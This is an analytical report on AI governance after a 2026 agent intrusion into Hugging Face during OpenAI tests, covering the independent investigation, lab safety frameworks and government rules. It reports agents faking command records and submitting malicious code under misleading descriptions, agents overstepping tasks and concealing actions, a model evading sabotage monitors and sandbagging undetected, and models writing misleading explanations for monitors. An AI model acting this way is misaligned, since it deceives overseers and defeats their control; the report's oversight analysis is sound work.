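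At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators warned that they might have missed subtler ones. They saw no agent succeed in erasing the record of something it had already done. OpenAI has said that none of the tampering it saw reached the logs its monitors read. That could be true if the monitors read a different record, but the investigators could not check because their agreement did not cover safeguards. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description.

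The extra visits improved the evidence a great deal. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. With only the planned two days, they would have relied on that selection. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by the simpler rule of including every run that had touched the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Outsiders who can't search a company's computers can still detect that it has handed over a partial set if they have a second record to compare.

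### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators had secured the right to describe these terms and to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any unmarked cuts that were important to their conclusions, and it had made none. One marked cut covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. OpenAI withheld these details to protect its intellectual property, but they would have helped outsiders understand why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them.

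One critic said OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The critic blamed the company, not the researchers, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the agency that investigates American air crashes, by law if companies would not agree. Wijk and colleagues see the episode as an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still going on, though no law required it to, and shared raw reasoning that companies normally keep secret.

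Both are right about different parts of the work. The investigators wrote their own conclusions and were open about what they didn't know. But they did not choose the questions, and the ones left out matter most for preventing a repeat. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. If so, it would be a serious mistake to let the company that did the training investigate on its own what in that training caused the attack.

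Limited access was clearly better than none for finding out what happened that week. But the limited access could do harm if people took the report as approval of OpenAI's safeguards, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

### What METR wants instead

METR had published a fuller proposal in late July, before the agreement with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests first establishing the basic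 facts through quicker, narrower inquiries, roughly like the August investigation.

| Access METR proposed | Access the investigators got in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes | None |

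The last kind of access would allow the experiment that comes closest to showing a cause, which OpenAI had not run itself. Outsiders would need the company's computers to run it, so METR's proposal depends on labs agreeing or governments compelling them.

METR has also tried to show that the July attack was not an isolated event. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. OpenAI had not used such monitoring on the July tests.

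The list cannot show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. METR picked its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta, although both were covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it first collected the cases. A company that publishes more about its agents' misbehaviour will look worse on such a list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. It also had Claude Opus 4.7 score the severity of the cases, seven of which came from the published record on Opus 4.7 itself.

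In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, instead of the usual practice of assessing one model when it is released. The July attack supports this. OpenAI had not intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack, so an assessment tied to a release would not have covered it.

In October, METR and Redwood reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has widened the monitoring to cover more of what its models do.

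Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The White House has since got six companies, including OpenAI, to agree to hire outside auditors. Auditors who work inside a company see more than visitors do, but the company can still decide what they may publish.

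### Three dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

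OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also promised to place outside assessors within the company and said it was finalising their contracts.

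Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. The accounts may also overlap, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Labs have a real interest in such rules, because they worry about evaluators taking their secrets to rivals, according to the Reuters article in The Straits Times.

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they affect what outsiders will be able to learn. In August the investigators relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they thanked for being forthcoming. Employees asked the same questions now have reason to say less, especially if they don't know what they are allowed to share. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what its staff may tell evaluators.

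The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and several oversight groups, including the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

### The powers of the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which is now the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, builds and sells the models. OpenAI set up this arrangement in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, did not object because OpenAI accepted their conditions. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

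Under the memorandum, the Foundation holds special Class N shares in the company. As long as it keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. It can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

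The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, cannot sit on the company's board. But he can attend its meetings, and the company must send him everything its directors receive about safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching conditions for Delaware.

The committee can therefore halt a release, but it is less clear whether it can halt training or an internal test. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, which supports the view that it can. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and the July agents were running in a test, mostly on a model OpenAI did not plan to release. To stop them, the committee would have had to rely on its more general approval right. The details of that right are in a contract between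 the Foundation and the company, and the memorandum also refers to a board resolution from September 2024. Neither was public as of September 2026. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the company's articles of incorporation also leave "safety and security decisions" undefined.

### How the Foundation has used them

Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had led to delays on many other occasions. He said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring and now tracks whether the company keeps its promises, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when the committee stepped in or why. There is no public record of the committee stopping a model for good.

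In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar," in the words of Saachi Jain, head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to OpenAI researchers' concerns and does not mention the committee. The company may have acted before the committee needed to, or the committee may have acted privately. On this evidence, people outside OpenAI can't credit the Foundation with the decision.

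The nonprofit's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was soon back in his job, and three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, according to its tax filing for that year. In September 2024 he left the committee and it gained the power to delay releases, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported.

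The committee is in a stronger position than the board was in 2023. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so staff and investors have less reason to fight it. The company has also promised the attorneys general that the committee may delay a model, and California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court.

### What could keep the committee from acting

The Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. Not For Private Gain found in September that every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's list of directors shows Altman on both. These shared directors are supposed to consider only the mission when acting for the Foundation and, on most subjects, to weigh shareholders' interests when acting for the company. OpenAI trains them every year on these duties. The conditions also required the Foundation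 to have a second director who sits only on its board within a year of the restructuring. With about a month left, OpenAI had not named one. Paul Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board and the committee.

A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove the company's directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of them in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation has a financial motive to move quickly too. It received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth some $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. A director who sincerely believes that a richer Foundation would do more good could let that belief affect a decision about a dangerous model.

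The committee may also know too little. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee in May or June that agents were reaching the internet. In July the warning had not even reached the leaders who decided to resume testing, so the committee may well have heard nothing.

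The Foundation could fix much of this itself. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must give it the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. The board could use this right to hire permanent staff for the committee. It could also try to get outside investigators the access that METR wanted and OpenAI withheld, including to the models involved in an incident, though the company could insist on protecting its trade secrets. Evaluators who find a problem could then report it directly to a body that can stop a release. But the Foundation's board would have to approve this, and most of its members are also directors of the company that the outsiders would examine.

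## Whether a lab can slow down on its own

The OpenAI Foundation can order OpenAI to delay a model, but a lab can also slow down without anyone ordering it to. Several labs have said in advance when they would slow down, in policies known as safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals don't.

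### How a safety framework works

A safety framework describes a dangerous ability a model might have, a test for it, the safeguards the company must then have, and what the company will do if it doesn't have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

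OpenAI mostly uses automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff can follow these with slower checks, such as trials by outside experts. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn everything it can do. They still treat the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top management decides.

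If a model reaches High, OpenAI can't release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level.

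OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the safeguards. One critic, in *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, points out that OpenAI never defined what would be good enough at the Critical level. Outside bodies test its models for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The critic suggests halting when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, doubts that the policy is much of a commitment, because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

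### What the policies require on loss of control

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for loss of control as such. The closest is its threshold for self-improvement. A model is Critical in that category if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce each new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI says it worries that its oversight would fall behind and people might lose control of the system. But if the company relied on the speed criterion, it could produce several more generations before it had to halt.

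OpenAI treats the abilities most closely linked to a runaway system, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown or undermining safeguards, only as subjects for research. It sets no thresholds for them and doesn't have to stop if it finds them. However, if a model is rated High or Critical in one of the three main areas, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, does list loss of control among the risks the company manages.

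The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July deals with loss of control more directly. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic mainly has in mind models working inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their own safety. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model won't carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic promises to report on the risk and expects to meet the recommendation itself, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

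Anthropic's other relevant threshold concerns automated AI research. In July the company narrowed it to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated research | A superhuman AI researcher, or new generations in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Models that could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress at double the earlier rate |
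| What the company must do alone | Halt until it has specified Critical safeguards | Improve security and monitoring, publish a risk report and have an outsider review it |
| What a careless rival changes | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Who decides | Top management, with oversight by the Foundation's safety committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; in some cases also the board and a trust that oversees the company |

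OpenAI would have to halt if research sped up beyond a set threshold. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, but crossing it has milder consequences.

### How the pause clauses changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer reported. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

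In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable.

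Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) also said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. This is a good reason to replace a vague threshold, but it doesn't explain why the company also dropped the duty to stop.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It would then wait until it could show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival, when a lab would be most tempted to take risks. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says it "would strongly consider"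 doing so.

OpenAI kept its clause about halting, but in April 2025 it loosened its rules on releasing models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a medium risk. Now, if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm the facts, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that it isn't meaningfully raising the overall risk.

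Of the two labs, only OpenAI still has a clause that could require it to stop on its own, and its management decides when the clause applies.

### A Critical model

After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had by then stopped using the research model behind most of the attack, but did not classify it as Critical.

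On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

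The slowdown, which included a pause in some training, was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the update.

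OpenAI therefore never had to stop all work on Astra. By the time it formally called the model Critical, it had also decided which safeguards were enough. A rule that a company can satisfy this way might lead to more safety work, but it can't guarantee a halt.

Some of the evidence for the release was good. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark the July agents had been working on, and planted targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the protections customers get, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

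But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test, nobody detected that it was doing so, and Astra sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and overall it broke rules less often than Sol. Still, a framework works only if the company can find out what its models can do, and a model that can hide its abilities weakens every later step.

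Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said the safeguards described in its own 186-page report made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She said pacing meant labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay.

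### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The company said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

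According to both accounts, senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. TNW noted that specialists who sit close to the engineers may have their warnings heard sooner, but that no single team now sees all the risks together. The lack of such a team matters for loss of control, which could involve hacking, deception and self-improvement at once.

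Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 after running an earlier safety team that the company later dissolved, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products." He now works for Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI slowed Astra about a week after the reported change, so the new arrangement didn't prevent a delay, but it may have made it harder for outsiders to know who would call for the next one.

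### Doubts about models that nobody has released

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on internal debates at both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources said that reward hacking can lead models to get around guardrails, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

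That might reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a loss of control. The July agents were running inside OpenAI, mostly on a model the company never planned to sell. Anthropic told Axios that a model isn't safe just because only its own staff can use it. The company said it might delay or withhold a release despite the cost. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

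Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. The public depends on the company to make that decision and may learn of it weeks after staff start using the model.

Two dozen sources can't show how many employees share these fears. A much larger group had signed a milder statement in July.

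### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers, all employees of leading AI companies. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. In an early count, 546 signers were from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind (2%). Hardly anyone from SpaceX, which owns xAI, seems to have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

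The signers warn that AI research may soon become automated and that AI could then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They write that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

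They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they propose no limit on models, no date and no rule for deciding when a slowdown should begin. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them want the option of a pause but don't want a pause itself.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement's wording was too soft. He said the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security failures, while many signers meant the end of humanity. He also doubted that security measures would help once AI began to improve itself rapidly. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signers. But the vagueness also lets the companies endorse the statement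 without changing anything they do.

The labs' lobbying may be a better guide to what they would accept. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits.

### Why each lab races

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

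Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both slow down or both race, they split it evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would cost each lab 200, and its probability is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. Each lab's payoff is its share of the market minus its expected loss from a catastrophe. If both slow down, for example, each lab's payoff is 50 − (5% × 200) = 40.

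| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −10, B gets 50 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 50, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 50 by racing and 40 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by racing and −10 by slowing down. Racing is better for Lab A either way, and Lab B is in the same position. So both race and get 0, although each would get 40 if both slowed down.

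The result depends on how bad a lab thinks a catastrophe would be. Racing gains a lab 30 in market share and raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the lab put its loss from a catastrophe above 300, it would do better to slow down whatever its rival did. People who believe that AI could kill everyone, themselves included, should presumably put the loss far higher than that. They may still race partly because they think their own restraint would hardly change the risk. If one lab's slowing down reduced the risk by only one point, the loss would have to exceed 3,000 for slowing down to be the better choice.

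Verification would change the incentives by making an agreement enforceable. Suppose both labs promise to slow down, inspectors catch four out of five violations, and a lab that is caught loses 15. The expected penalty for racing is then 12, which is more than the 10 a lab gains by racing, so both labs do better to keep their promise. If inspectors caught only one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Verification would also give each lab less reason to race out of fear that the other was secretly racing.

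This works only if inspectors find the cheating in time. If a few months' head start were enough to build a model that improved itself beyond anyone's control, a later fine would be useless. Labs also can't simply make such a deal among themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, mentioned problems with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. And a deal between American labs wouldn't bind Chinese ones, which is why the signers want an international effort. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause."

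### Slowing down without quitting

Labs have options between racing and stopping. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August but still released it in early September, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical cybersecurity rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Amodei wrote in September that labs must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026).

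The payoff table leaves out such partial measures. In the example, a lab that could remove ten points of risk by giving up less than 20 in market share would gain, even if its rival raced. thezvi argues that labs spend less on alignment than would serve their own interests, and that moving staff from improving models to making them safer might increase sales.

These cases show that a lab can withstand delays of weeks, but not that it could withstand the months or years that a hard alignment problem might take to solve. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. By then OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run.

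Anthropic's main argument for staying in the race is that a careful company at the front does more good than one that drops out. There is some evidence for this. thezvi, though critical of the 2026 policy, credits Anthropic's early framework with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and California and New York later included the idea in state laws. A lab that had stopped building frontier models would probably have had less influence on its rivals, and it couldn't have studied the newest systems from the inside.

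But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Even a careful leader also pushes its rivals to move faster. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

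The argument would be more convincing if a lab said in advance what would make it stop even if its rivals continued. Anthropic's 2023 policy did so.

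## Government rules: the White House accord, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

A government can bind every lab in its jurisdiction, so a lab that obeys doesn't lose ground to a competitor that ignores the same rules. That would remove the main reason labs give for not slowing down alone. By December 2026, three government instruments dealt directly with the most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six American companies. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are laws.

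### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text fills one page. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

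1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. These should also keep models from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
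4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, has negotiated agreements that companies had to obey. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the signers say they "will" do is meet regularly and agree on standards. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*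 that key terms such as "alignment" are also undefined.

The government might still have a way to enforce the accord. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said in the WBOI interview *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive trade practice. But a company that says it believes it should hire an auditor hasn't clearly deceived anyone if it never hires one.

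On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

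These dates make the commitments easier for the FTC to enforce, since it can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. It is less certain that the FTC would act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He would be enforcing an agreement that the president praised for its "self-policing".

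The White House accord sets dates but leaves the quality of the auditing and testing to the companies. According to Business Standard, it has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company can choose its auditor, agree with the auditor on what it may examine, and receive the findings privately. METR and Redwood Research worked under similar limits at OpenAI in August, except that they could publish their findings.

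Following the accord in the spring of 2026 would probably have helped OpenAI, because an internal team checking its monitoring might have noticed that the company was not monitoring its hacking tests. However, a company could read "training and deployment" as excluding tests. The accord would have helped less on 27 June, when staff understood the alert and let the test continue. None of the four layers specifies who must stop a model after an alarm or requires a company to tell its victims.

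### The June order and its secret framework

The accord leaves testing to the companies and their auditors, but an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites companies to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A previous draft had allowed 90 days, and an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text states that the order should not be read as a licensing scheme. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their abilities.

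David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the shorter period because labs could comply without delaying releases. He said the order was meant only for models with a real jump in hacking ability, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports.

In early August, officials described the detailed framework to the leading companies, which agreed to it. The officials then decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people who knew about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

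In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signers ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) accepts that officials may have to keep some parts secret, but argues that the public should know the standards and how the process works. The groups warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour their models over smaller labs' models, and say that Congress needs to see it to write a law.

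The complaint seems right about most of the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or to the consequences of a bad review. Unless people outside government know those consequences, they can't tell whether a review could delay a dangerous model.

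The review would not have caught the July agents, because companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and OpenAI had no plan to release the research model behind most of the attack. Under one reported term, a company's own employees would have limited access to a model while the government holds it. This would restrict internal use, which Nolan notes is often overlooked in proposals for governing AI. But the restriction would last 30 days at most, and only for a model that the company had volunteered.

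### What the EU requires on loss of control

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

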